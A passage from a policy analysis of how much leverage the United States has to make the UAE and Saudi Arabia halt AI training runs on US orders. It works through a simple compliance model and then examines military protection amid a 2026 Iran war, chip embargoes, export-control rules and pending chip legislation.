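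If the host loses faith in Washington's promises, c rises to 0.4. Its dependence is still 100, but leverage drops to 10. Complying now leaves the host at −40, while defying still leaves it at −30, so it defies the order.

| Situation | L | p | c | Leverage | Host with a net gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | Complies |
| Weak assurance | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | Defies |
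| Weak assurance, twice the dependence | 200 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | Could go either way |
| Partly repaired assurance | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | Complies |
| Weak threat | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | Defies |

Large dependence alone therefore doesn't give large leverage. Doubling the host's dependence only makes it indifferent between obeying and refusing, while lowering c from 0.4 to 0.2 makes it obey with no extra dependence. If p and c are equal, leverage is zero however much the host stands to lose.

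A halt order could itself raise c. If Cook is right that the Gulf states use AI as insurance, a permanent shutdown would take that insurance away, because American companies would have less at stake in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh and Washington would perhaps have less reason to defend the Gulf states. A short pause with a clear end would carry much less of this risk.

The US government can affect c well before a crisis. The Middle East Institute's paper recommended publishing the security and reporting requirements attached to the 2025 chip approvals, mainly to give investors certainty. Publishing them would also show a host government what it must do to keep its chips. Threatening to withhold those chips in unrelated disputes would have the opposite effect. The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* reported that experts had suggested the administration might use AI deals as leverage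 in tariff talks. A ruler has less reason to give up a training run to protect his chips if he expects Washington to threaten them again soon over an unrelated issue such as aluminium.

Washington can also try persuasion. If the host in the example comes to believe that it faces a danger of 35 instead of 10, its net gain falls from 20 to −5, and it should stop even without pressure. Sharing evidence may do more than another threat, though a letter as vague as Lutnick's would not.

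### Secret continuation

A host might also agree to stop but continue in secret. Suppose Washington has a 0.3 chance of catching it and would then treat it like an open defier, but would otherwise treat it like a state that complied. The host's chance of losing American support is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.22, compared with 0.1 for honest compliance. Multiplying the difference of 0.12 by the loss of 100 gives leverage of only 12.

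The baseline host with a net gain of 20 would therefore cheat. Cheating leaves it at −2 on average, compared with −10 for honest compliance and −30 for open defiance, so the threat is strong enough to deter open defiance but not cheating.

Washington would need a better than even chance of detecting cheating to make this host comply honestly. It could also threaten a harsher response to cheating than to open refusal. If a host caught cheating has a 0.9 chance of losing support, leverage over cheating rises to 24, which is just enough. Secrecy may also reduce the host's gain. If the host can hide only half the work and its net gain falls from 20 to 10, honest compliance is again the better choice.

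The relevant chance is that of detecting the work itself, which may be much lower than the chance of noticing missing chips. Patel and colleagues quoted Sacks as saying that an inspector could simply count the server racks to check that nobody had moved the chips to China. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, a critique of the deals on the forum LessWrong, replied that the host could swap the chips for dummies. Even an accurate count would not show what the chips were computing.

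### Protection and chips as separate threats

So far L has stood for all American support together, but Washington could stop shipping chips and keep defending the country. Each kind of support then has its own loss and its own odds of being withdrawn, and the total leverage is the sum of the leverage from each kind.

Suppose protection makes up 80 of the 100 and chips 20. The host thinks Washington is very unlikely to abandon it to Iranian missiles over a data centre, so for protection p is 0.1 and c is 0.05. It thinks a chip embargo is quite likely, so for chips p is 0.8 and c is 0.1. Protection then contributes 4 to leverage and chips contribute 14, for a total of 18. A host with a net gain of 20 would defy the order, even though it could hardly survive without the protection.

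US leverage over the Gulf states is therefore less than the total value of what the United States does for them, because a threat too drastic to believe adds little. If Soliman's separation of chips from defence holds, the leverage from each should also be counted separately, though the July 2026 upgrade makes the separation less clear for the UAE.

### What the test leaves out

The test treats each government as one person with one set of aims, which is a fair approximation in the Gulf. Chavez noted that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, so the man who would answer the American request also runs the company that would have to stop. The approximation is much less accurate for Washington. Just Security reported that the 2025 deals had split the administration between officials wary of China and those closer to the technology industry. A Gulf ruler would have to guess which group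 would decide on the punishment.

The test also assumes that the ruler knows the odds, but nobody can look up p or c. Even Washington may not know how it would respond to a refusal until one happens. And the ruler may not weigh losses in proportion to their probability. If he could lose his throne without American protection, he might obey to avoid even a small added risk, which would make US leverage larger than the formula suggests.

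Finally, the test allows no bargaining. In the case of weak assurance, the host preferred defiance by a margin of 10, so compensation worth slightly more than 10 would make it comply. Washington could offer money, computing time in the United States or a firm date for restarting. In practice, neither side would know the least the other would accept, and according to the 1988 article, bargaining theorists see this ignorance as the reason people haggle. A host that would have complied without compensation could hold out for some, and the training run would continue in the meantime.

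## American military protection as a source of pressure

The Iran war has given both Gulf governments reason to doubt that the US would keep protecting them even if they obeyed a halt order. Part of this doubt comes from the American promises, which are weaker than their titles suggest.

### What the United States has promised

A security guarantee is a promise, legally binding or not, to help defend another state. Qatar has the clearest American guarantee in the Gulf. After Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha in September 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to reassure the Qataris. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025), he promised to treat any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States and to respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones "if necessary".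 CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* called such an explicit guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country.

The order still leaves the president a lot of discretion. He judges which measures are appropriate, Qatar cannot enforce the promise in an American court, and a later president could revoke the order by signing another. The pledge's weight is unclear, according to an AP report in the Nashua Telegraph (2025).

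The UAE has nothing as explicit. Its 1994 defence cooperation agreement provides for joint training, American equipment stored in the country and transfers of advanced weapons, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and US Defense Systems Cooperation*. President Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026) notes that only one other country holds that status. In May 2025, the two defence ministries signed a letter of intent to build on the partnership (Breaking Defense, 2025). The aims quoted in the U.S. Army's *Texas Guard Pairs with United Arab Emirates in State Partnership Program* are readiness, forces that can work together and joint innovation, and do not include a duty to fight for each other.

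The Soufan Center (2025) reported that Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman wanted a permanent pact that a later president could not easily reverse, but that many experts doubted the Senate would approve one. He got a Strategic Defense Agreement instead, in Washington on 18 November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists its benefits as easier access for American defence firms, Saudi money to help cover US costs, and Saudi confirmation that the United States is the kingdom's main strategic partner. The fact sheet mentions no American duty to defend the kingdom. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the agreement also expands US military access rights, so on paper the Saudis gave at least as much as they received.

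Trump also announced that day that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally, and formalised the designation on 13 January 2026 in the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on Designation of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026). DLA Piper's *Saudi Arabia’s designation as a major non-NATO ally* (2025) explained that the status brings benefits in defence trade and simplifies some rules for commercial arms sales. But Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step* noted that it does not oblige either country to defend the other and that the United States can revoke it at any time. Biden revoked Afghanistan's status in 2022.

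A ratified treaty is harder for the United States to abandon. It needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, binds the country under international law, and stays in force when a new president takes office. Even then, an ally can't be certain what help it will get. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each chooses the action it "deems necessary". President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, though he had to give a year's notice, which no Gulf state could count on in a dispute over a data centre.

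The United States could therefore downgrade its security ties with the UAE or Saudi Arabia without breaking a treaty. That makes it legally easy to punish a state for refusing to halt AI, but hard to reassure a state that obeying would protect those ties.

### How quickly a withdrawal would hurt

An Iranian ballistic missile reaches the UAE within minutes of launch. American satellites can detect the heat of its engine well before ground radar picks up the missile, and the warning the United States shares gives air-defence crews time to prepare and civilians time to take cover. If the United States stopped sharing it, the UAE would notice at the next attack.

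A country can defend itself with interceptors, the missiles that destroy incoming ones, only until its stock runs out. In January 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale to Saudi Arabia of 730 of the newest interceptors for the American Patriot system. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) put the price at $9.0 billion, or about $12 million per missile including related equipment. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, delivered roughly 600 of these missiles to all customers in 2025, so the Saudi order would take more than a year's output. Crews commonly fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile, so the order would cover 365 incoming missiles, or about five weeks of attacks at ten a day.

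Aircraft would fail more slowly without American support. In February 2026 the Defense Security Cooperation Agency announced another possible sale to Saudi Arabia, of $3.0 billion in spare parts, repairs and software support for F-15 fighters. Other countries that fly the F-15 need American permission to pass parts on. Without new parts, the Saudi air force could keep some aircraft flying by using up its stores and then stripping other aircraft.

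No American government has cut either state off completely, so the timings below are estimates from how each kind of support works.

| American support | When the host would feel its loss | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of missile launches | Minutes to hours, if under attack | Its own radars, with less notice |
| Patriot interceptors | Days to weeks under heavy fire, much later in peacetime | South Korean or European systems, after years of deliveries and training |
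| Maintenance crews and software support | Weeks | Local staff for routine work; British firms for British-supplied aircraft |
| Spare parts for F-15s | Weeks to months | Existing stores and parts from grounded aircraft |
| US forces at local bases | Days to weeks, though an announcement alone might embolden Iran | French, Pakistani or Turkish forces, on a smaller scale |
| F-35 fighters and tanks not yet delivered | Years | European or South Korean models |

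Both states had begun to diversify before the war by ordering South Korean interceptors. But Patriot batteries cannot fire these interceptors, which need their own launchers, radars and trained crews.

Under a one-day deadline, only the fastest of these losses would matter, so the pressure Washington gains from protecting the host state depends heavily on whether that state is under attack when the order arrives.

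### The war with Iran up to December 2026

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. After its first week, Marks judged in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the Gulf's air defences had worked, with the UAE intercepting ballistic missiles and Qatar thwarting several attacks.

They did not protect every data centre. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain, according to Joseph Farsakh's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, published by CSIS. The strikes disrupted banking and payments across a region of 50 million people, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including facilities of Nvidia and Oracle, both partners in Stargate UAE.

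Marks argued that a 5 GW campus needs the same layered air defence as an oil refinery. If so, the UAE's AI plans add to its need for American protection, because every new site needs interceptors, which are already in short supply.

A deal between the United States and Iran briefly stopped the fighting in mid-June. According to Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts cited in Nakhoul's *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (2026), the war had left Iran undefeated and Gulf confidence in American protection "deeply shaken". In early July projectiles hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States bombed Iran in response. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said they had targeted American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026).

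On 12 July Iran fired missiles and drones at Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, hours after a third round of American strikes (Arab News, *Iran attacks Qatar, Bahrain and UAE after fresh US strikes over Hormuz*, 2026). The explicit US guarantee to Qatar, by then nine months old, did not deter the attack.

The war also drained the American stockpile. In late August a US defence official called the shortage of advanced interceptors in Europe "beyond critical", according to Arab News' *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are ‘beyond critical’* (2026).

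By September the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, were attacking Saudi Arabia with missiles and drones. The kingdom was running low on interceptors and asked France, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt for help, regional officials told AP (Naharnet, *Saudis seek allies' help as missile defenses run low*, 2026). One official cited the shrinking American stock of interceptors as the reason. The United States shared intelligence and helped with planning but stayed out of the fighting. Vice President JD Vance said Washington was in constant contact with the Saudis and had talked directly to the Houthis.

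Houthi missiles hit Riyadh's main airport on 10 and 11 October, killing at least 13 people. i24NEWS's *Saudi Arabia running low on interceptors to defend against Houthi missile strikes* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the Saudis had been moving air-defence batteries around the country to protect palaces and energy sites. The US sent advisers but resisted requests for military help to push the Houthis back. More interceptors would not have solved everything, since experts interviewed for CBS News' *Saudi Arabia spends billions on its military* (2026) also blamed geography and changing Houthi tactics.

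Neither conflict was close to ending in early December. Trump ruled out further agreements with Iran (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, *Middle East conflict*, 2026). Qatar's prime minister conceded that mediation sometimes reached a stalemate (Arab News, *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration*, 2026). Strikes hit a gas tanker in the Strait of Hormuz on 2 December and tankers off the UAE's east coast on 4 and 5 December (Vigil Consilium, *Iran–Gulf weekly brief*, 2026). An American F-16 came down near the strait on 4 December, for disputed reasons. On 6 December a projectile hit a well-known office tower in central Riyadh, and the Houthis claimed the attack (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, *Middle East War*, 2026).

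### Did American ties protect the Gulf or endanger it?

The Gulf states cannot defend themselves alone. Saudi Arabia is among the world's biggest arms buyers, yet within weeks of serious Houthi attacks it was choosing which buildings to leave undefended. Marks is right that Gulf crews performed well, but their best systems fire American missiles, and the crews' skill is no help once those run out.

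Farsakh drew almost the opposite lesson, that alignment with Washington may have brought the attacks. Gulf governments did not start the war, and he wrote that Washington had not meaningfully consulted them before starting it. The UAE had aligned itself most with the United States and Israel, recognising Israel in the 2020 Abraham Accords and working closely with Israeli intelligence. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait had kept more distance, and Iran attacked them less fiercely. Farsakh also reported that the Amazon infrastructure hosting Gulf banks was processing targeting data for American military operations, which would help explain why Iran treated data centres as military sites.

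The comparison between states only partly supports his argument. Iranian strikes halted gas production in Qatar, which had kept its distance from Washington. Goldman Sachs, which he cites, projected that a long conflict could shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by as much as 14 percent each, against roughly 5 percent for the UAE and 3 percent for Saudi Arabia. Those figures mostly reflect how much each country needs the Strait of Hormuz, so they are weak evidence of whom Iran wanted to punish. They do show that keeping a distance from Washington did not keep a country out of the war, and Saudi caution did not prevent the Houthi attacks either.

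Both lessons can be true, because American ties could attract missiles that only American interceptors can stop. A ruler deciding whether to obey a halt order has to judge whether Iran would leave his country alone if the Americans left. If he thinks it would, he has much less to lose from their departure, and the US threat to withdraw protection is weaker. If he thinks Iran would take advantage of their absence, the war has made him more dependent on them than before.

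Gulf behaviour so far suggests that the rulers expect Iran to press its advantage. Farsakh himself expected them to seek more autonomy without breaking with Washington, and thought they were unlikely to move their technology investments elsewhere. In November a senior Emirati official hoped for a diplomatic breakthrough but was preparing for escalation, according to Arab News' *UAE says hoping for breakthrough yet ‘braced for the worst’* (2026). A government that expects escalation has little reason to give up protection from the United States, its strongest defender.

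### Could Washington afford to withdraw?

A complete withdrawal would hurt the United States almost at once. Emirati defences help protect the American troops at Al Dhafra and the Stargate site nearby. If Washington let those defences run down over a dispute with G42, it would expose both. Oil was above $100 a barrel in September even with American forces in the region, and the price would probably rise further if the Gulf were undefended. CSIS's Yacoubian and Zabin predicted in *If Compute is the New Oil* that data centres would bind Washington to the Gulf more tightly than American doctrine acknowledged. By that logic, each shipment of American chips makes the threat to withdraw protection slightly less credible, because more American property then depends on the host's air defences.

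Threats of smaller punishments are much more credible. Interceptors sent to Riyadh can't go to Europe, so the United States could delay deliveries to a disobedient host without weakening itself militarily, and would even gain some benefit. It could also slow F-15 repairs, postpone exercises or revoke Saudi Arabia's ally status. A partial precedent is from 2021, when the United States removed its own Patriot batteries from Saudi Arabia while the Houthis were firing at the kingdom. The Pentagon was moving scarce equipment, not punishing anyone, but the Saudis learned that the United States could withdraw air defences during an attack.

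The shortage also gives Washington an excuse for deliberate delays, but it can make those delays less effective as pressure. If missiles arrive late, the host may not know whether it is being punished or the factory is behind, so it can't tell whether obeying would have brought them sooner. In terms of the compliance test, the shortage raises the chance that the host loses support even after complying. To use delays as pressure, American officials would have to tell the ruler privately that the delay is deliberate and what would end it.

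Threatening to withhold warnings of missile launches would be the fastest way for the US to apply pressure, but it is also the least credible threat. If a missile then killed civilians in Abu Dhabi, everyone would know that the US had withheld the warning, and every other American ally would wonder whether the US might do the same to it.

### Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment

Glenn Snyder's article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) described two fears that allies have about each other. One is abandonment, in which an ally leaves or fails to give the help its partner expects. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags its partner into a fight over interests the partner doesn't share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that binds itself closely to its protector is less likely to face an enemy alone, but more likely to end up in the protector's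 wars.

The UAE's experience looks more like entrapment, because it stood close to Washington and came under heavy fire in a war it had not started. Saudi Arabia's looks more like abandonment, because it signed a defence agreement with the United States in November 2025 and less than a year later Washington declined to fight the Houthis. Washington itself feared entrapment in Yemen, and it had not strictly broken its word. In the 2025 fact sheet, the White House described the United States as a "regional security enabler" and said that partners like Saudi Arabia would shoulder more responsibility, which is roughly what happened.

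Snyder thought that a firm commitment reduces the stronger ally's influence, because a partner that is sure of support whatever it does has no reason to fear losing it. This suggests that the vague American promises to the Gulf are a good basis for pressure. But a halt order also needs an assurance that a state that complies will be protected, and the events of autumn 2026 made Saudi Arabia doubt whether help would come at all.

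A fear of abandonment could still make Riyadh cooperate. A government short of interceptors has a strong reason to please the country that makes them, as long as it thinks pleasing Washington works. The UAE's fear of entrapment could have either effect. An order to stop AI work might look like one more American decision made without consulting the UAE. But a campus that has visibly stopped might be a less tempting target for Iran, and stopping would also please Washington. In that case, officials who worry about entrapment might be the easiest people in Abu Dhabi to persuade.

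### Saudi Arabia's pacts with Pakistan and Turkey

Saudi Arabia had started to seek additional protection before the war. In September 2025, days after Israel's strike on Doha, it signed a mutual defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan. The two countries agreed to treat aggression against either as aggression against both, according to Open Magazine's *What is the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement?* (2026). That wording is stronger than anything the White House has described in its own agreement with Saudi Arabia.

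Turkey joined Saudi Arabia and Pakistan on 7 August 2026 in a new agreement, signed in Mecca, that treats an armed attack on any of the three as an attack on all (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia, Turkiye and Pakistan sign Makkah joint defense agreement*, 2026). *Saudi, Pak, Turkey forge Mecca Pact* (Raj, 2026) reports that Turkish officials insisted the agreement does not replace existing security arrangements. The Saudis evidently wanted to add to their American protection rather than replace it.

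The Houthi attacks tested the new pact within weeks. Its clause treating an attack on one member as an attack on all did not produce an automatic response, and little happened at first. Regional officials told AP in September that the Saudis had asked Pakistan for air-defence support, but Pakistani and Turkish officials said they had received no request for help against the Houthis, so one side was mistaken or being diplomatic.

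Saudi Arabia did receive help later. *Mecca defence alliance* (Pavithran, 2026) reported that the three governments renewed their commitment on 28 November. Pakistani troops left for Saudi Arabia at about the same time. According to Vigil Consilium, Pakistan's army did not announce how many were going, what they would do or under which agreement. On 6 December, Turkey's foreign minister said his country had given Saudi Arabia air-defence support under the pact. Saudi Arabia also signed a defence cooperation agreement with Qatar that week.

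The pacts with Pakistan and Turkey give Riyadh useful protection against a slow American withdrawal. Pakistani soldiers can guard bases and oil facilities, and Turkey makes air-defence systems. But neither country makes Patriot interceptors or could replace American satellite warnings, and the help took more than two months to arrive. The pacts would do little for Riyadh if Washington gave it one day to comply. Over several years they could substantially weaken the American threat, particularly if Turkish factories begin to supply Saudi air-defence batteries in quantity.

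The UAE is outside the Mecca pact. It has hosted a French base in Abu Dhabi since 2009, but France can't match American forces in the region. The UAE is also much closer to Iran than Riyadh is, and its privileged access to chips is tied to its American defence status. A threat to its protection would therefore probably put more pressure on Abu Dhabi than a similar threat would put on Riyadh. The Saudis were already short of interceptors and had heard Washington decline to fight, so American officials might achieve more by offering them missiles in return for a halt than by threatening to withhold missiles.

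## The supply of American chips as a source of pressure

Washington could stop selling chips to a Gulf state without exposing American troops or leaving a city undefended, so a ruler would find this threat easier to believe than a threat to withdraw protection. But an embargo works slowly because it stops only future shipments. Installed chips can keep training and running models for as long as the site has electricity, cooling and competent staff.

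American law claims some authority over chips that have already left the country. An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, including those that start doing so after the chips are delivered. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The threatened penalty for misusing installed chips is therefore still the loss of future shipments.

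### What an embargo would remove, and when

US export controls on AI chips also cover related software and technical information, so an embargo could cut off much more than the chips. The timings here are estimates, because no AI data centre of this size has been through an embargo.

Gulf states would lose American cloud services and AI models first. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off foreign users within hours. Under a similar order, programmers in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh who use such models to write code would lose them the same day and work more slowly, but a local cluster can keep training a model without a connection to the United States.

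Losing vendor support would hurt as soon as something broke that local staff couldn't fix. A large cluster has thousands of cables, pumps and switches besides its chips, and engineers from Nvidia and the server makers help find faults, particularly in a new site's first months. Losing them would probably hurt the UAE more than Saudi Arabia. Just Security cited an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent studied in the country, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's. However, foreign experts who aren't American could stay.

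Replacement parts would take months to run short. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 148 chip faults and 72 memory faults in 54 days of training on about 16,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, a site with 35,000 chips would lose about nine a day, or about 120 in two weeks and 3,200 (9 percent) in a year. Real losses would probably be smaller because a restart clears many faults, and the site could replace some lost chips with spares or parts from broken servers.

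Software already on the machines would keep working. Developers could still download the many open-source programs used in training, but they would get no new versions of Nvidia's own drivers. Over several months the site would miss bug fixes and support for new techniques. The lack of updates could become urgent much sooner if a security flaw were discovered, because Iranian hackers could exploit it at the site after Nvidia had fixed it everywhere else.

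Losing access to new chips would do the most damage in the end, but it would first affect the next data centre to be built, because a finished one doesn't need any. The best-known case of a company giving way to an American supply ban is ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying it. ZTE announced within a month that its main operations had stopped, and it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine to have the ban lifted. The main difference is that ZTE needed American parts for everything it made, whereas a data centre has most of what it needs on the day it opens.

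### How far a 100 MW site would fall behind

Suppose G42 or Humain installs all 35,000 chips from its November 2025 licence, which would draw about 100 MW, and the United States then cuts it off completely.

The damage depends on how fast computing power grows elsewhere. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading AI clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019, through both better chips and more of them. At that rate, after t months the largest cluster would be 2^(t/9) times as powerful as it was at the start, while the Gulf site would stay the same.

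OpenAI's Abilene site was already three times as large as this one in the spring of 2026, so it is generous to assume that this site would start at a third of the size of the largest cluster.

| Time since the cut-off | Growth of the largest cluster | Gulf site as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times | 33% |
| Two weeks | 1.04 times | 32% |
| One month | 1.08 times | 31% |
| One year | 2.5 times | 13% |
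| Two years | 6.3 times | 5% |

After two years, the site would no longer matter in a race to build the best models. If growth has slowed to one doubling a year, the site would be at 8 percent instead of 5, which is hardly better. In a two-week crisis, the site would lose about one percentage point because of the embargo.

In those two weeks, the site's 35,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice what Epoch AI estimated for the whole training of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. This assumes that each chip can perform about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second and that a training run achieves 40 percent of that. The total isn't enough to train a frontier model from scratch by the standards of late 2026, but it could be enough to finish a run that was nearly complete when the order came. If the dangerous model already exists, the site can keep running it.

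A site cut off from new chips could also become more dangerous each year, even as it fell behind its rivals. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued and the new methods reached the Gulf, the same 35,000 chips could after a year train a model that would have needed almost three times as many at the start. An embargo mostly hurts a host by setting it back relative to its rivals, but whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do.

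### Chips still to come

Both states have received only a small part of the chips they plan to buy. Even Humain's full allowance would be about 6 percent of what it said it would buy. If the full campus in Abu Dhabi had the same ratio of chips to power as the 100 MW site, it would hold about 1.75 million chips, fifty times G42's original allowance.

Washington has already used this backlog as leverage. The Commerce Department took six months after the 2025 deals to approve the first large exports, and Just Security reported that it did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. This shows that withholding chips can win concessions from Abu Dhabi. But the UAE had already promised the money and had half a year to produce it, so the case is weak evidence that the UAE would immediately stop a valuable project on US orders.

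The United States has the most leverage from future chip shipments now, while neither state has much computing worth halting. By the time either has a cluster large enough to cause an AI crisis, it will already have received the chips for it. The effect of a threat to withhold more would then depend on how much the state still wanted to expand and on its need to replace old chips.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

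Until July 2026, the Commerce Department's export regulations placed the UAE in groups D:3 and D:4, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* moved it from both groups to A:5, alongside America's close allies.

Membership of A:5 would normally remove the need for chip licences, but the department kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients. The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, as well as G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. A shipment is exempt only if the recipient and every end user are on the list.

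| Buyer | Licence needed for AI chips? | How Washington could stop shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | No | Amend the list or impose a new control |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | The same, or let the approval expire |
| The eight American companies in the UAE | No | The same, or give the company an order at home |
| Other Emirati companies, including MGX | Yes, though MGX can expect favourable treatment | Refuse or delay the licence |
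| Humain and other Saudi buyers | Yes | Refuse or delay the licence |

The rule ended the security and reporting conditions on new shipments to G42, as well as the limits that licences had placed on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres. G42 may still keep some of these safeguards, since Morgan Lewis expected the systems that Emirati companies had built for the earlier licences to shape what Washington asks of other firms in the region.

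Under the rule, G42's approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise, and G42 and Core42 must reapply if they have not become US companies by then. Morgan Lewis pointed out that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. The department can therefore interpret the requirement generously or strictly. This uncertainty also gives G42 a reason to take delivery of as many chips as possible before the deadline, because Washington can't withhold chips that have already been delivered.

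### How quickly Washington could reverse it

The department could legally remove G42 from the list in a day. American export law exempts such changes from advance notice and public comment, which is why the July rule took effect on the day the department released it, four days before its formal publication.

The department might not need to change the list. Under the rule, approval does not override controls based on who will use an item or for what. Those controls are the basis for "is informed" letters like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic, so a private letter to Nvidia could stop deliveries to G42 at once. The department would need grounds, such as a risk that the chips would serve Chinese military intelligence, and refusing a halt order might not qualify. It could more easily put G42 on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods, because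 the test for listing is whether an organisation acts against US national security or foreign policy interests.

The November 2026 rule shows how fast the government can act against whole countries. The department filed it on 16 November, and three days later sellers needed licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion can also face import restrictions and a lower export status, and the companies involved can face blacklisting and temporary export bans. The rule is aimed at China's use of foreign data centres, but the government could use the same punishments against a state that defied a halt order.

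The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, even though the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. Good relations with Commerce may therefore protect the UAE less than they seemed to in July.

### Did Washington give its leverage away?

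Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy argued in Just Security that the administration gave up control over computing, potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and asked for very little in return. They expected the US government to have less legal authority in the Gulf and to see less of what happens there, and the UAE to gain influence over American AI policy.

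The Commerce Department presented the upgrade as a reward and a sound risk. In the Federal Register it cited the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that an American export control officer stationed there works with the local authorities against smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investment at home with investment in American data centres. These are reasons to trust the UAE not to pass chips to an enemy, but they don't address whether it would switch the chips off on a US order.

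The critics are right that the rule reduces Washington's everyday leverage. The department expected it to eliminate about fifty licence applications a year, for chips and other goods combined, and each application was a chance to ask questions or set terms. The most serious loss for a halt order is the reporting, because Washington would need to know what was running in a building before it could tell whether the work had stopped.

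They are less convincing about an emergency. Washington can still cut G42 off within days, and G42 now has more to lose than it did under the old licences. Leber and his co-authors thought the upgrade might not survive a change of leadership in Washington or a shift in relations. But Washington has just praised the UAE in public and would find it embarrassing to blacklist the country's main AI company, and Emirati officials know this. Under the compliance test, the July rule increased the possible loss but probably made Washington less likely to impose it.

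A rule issued in November has partly answered the criticism that the end of licensing removed the limits on Chinese remote access. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explained that US export controls had not themselves forbidden foreign data centres to rent computing to Chinese companies, so the restriction came from licence conditions. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that rents such companies more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. Because the rule is a control on use, G42's place on the approved list does not exempt it.

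### Saudi Arabia still has to ask

Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4, so Humain needs a licence for each purchase and must accept its conditions. US officials could punish Riyadh by leaving its applications unanswered, without issuing a new rule or publicly reversing policy.

Licensing also lets Washington prepare for a crisis. It could write into future Saudi licences a duty to pause specified work on request and to admit inspectors. Continuing the work after such a request would then break American export law. Morgan Lewis noted that the regulations forbid anyone who knows of a violation connected with an item from dealing in it. The ban covers servicing, so Nvidia's engineers would have to stop maintaining the chips. To add such a duty to G42's new shipments, Washington would first have to restore licensing or get the UAE to agree.

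The Saudis have a grievance over a rule that favours the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel. Just Security doubted that this preference would last, and Morgan Lewis expected the rule to become the template for other Gulf states. Washington could therefore still offer Riyadh the same large benefit it gave the UAE, and ask in exchange for a halt agreement, which it did not ask of the UAE.

### Congress and Nvidia at the end of 2026

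Three chip bills were close to joining the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, in early December. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that his was the last approval needed to attach them and described what they would do:

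- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

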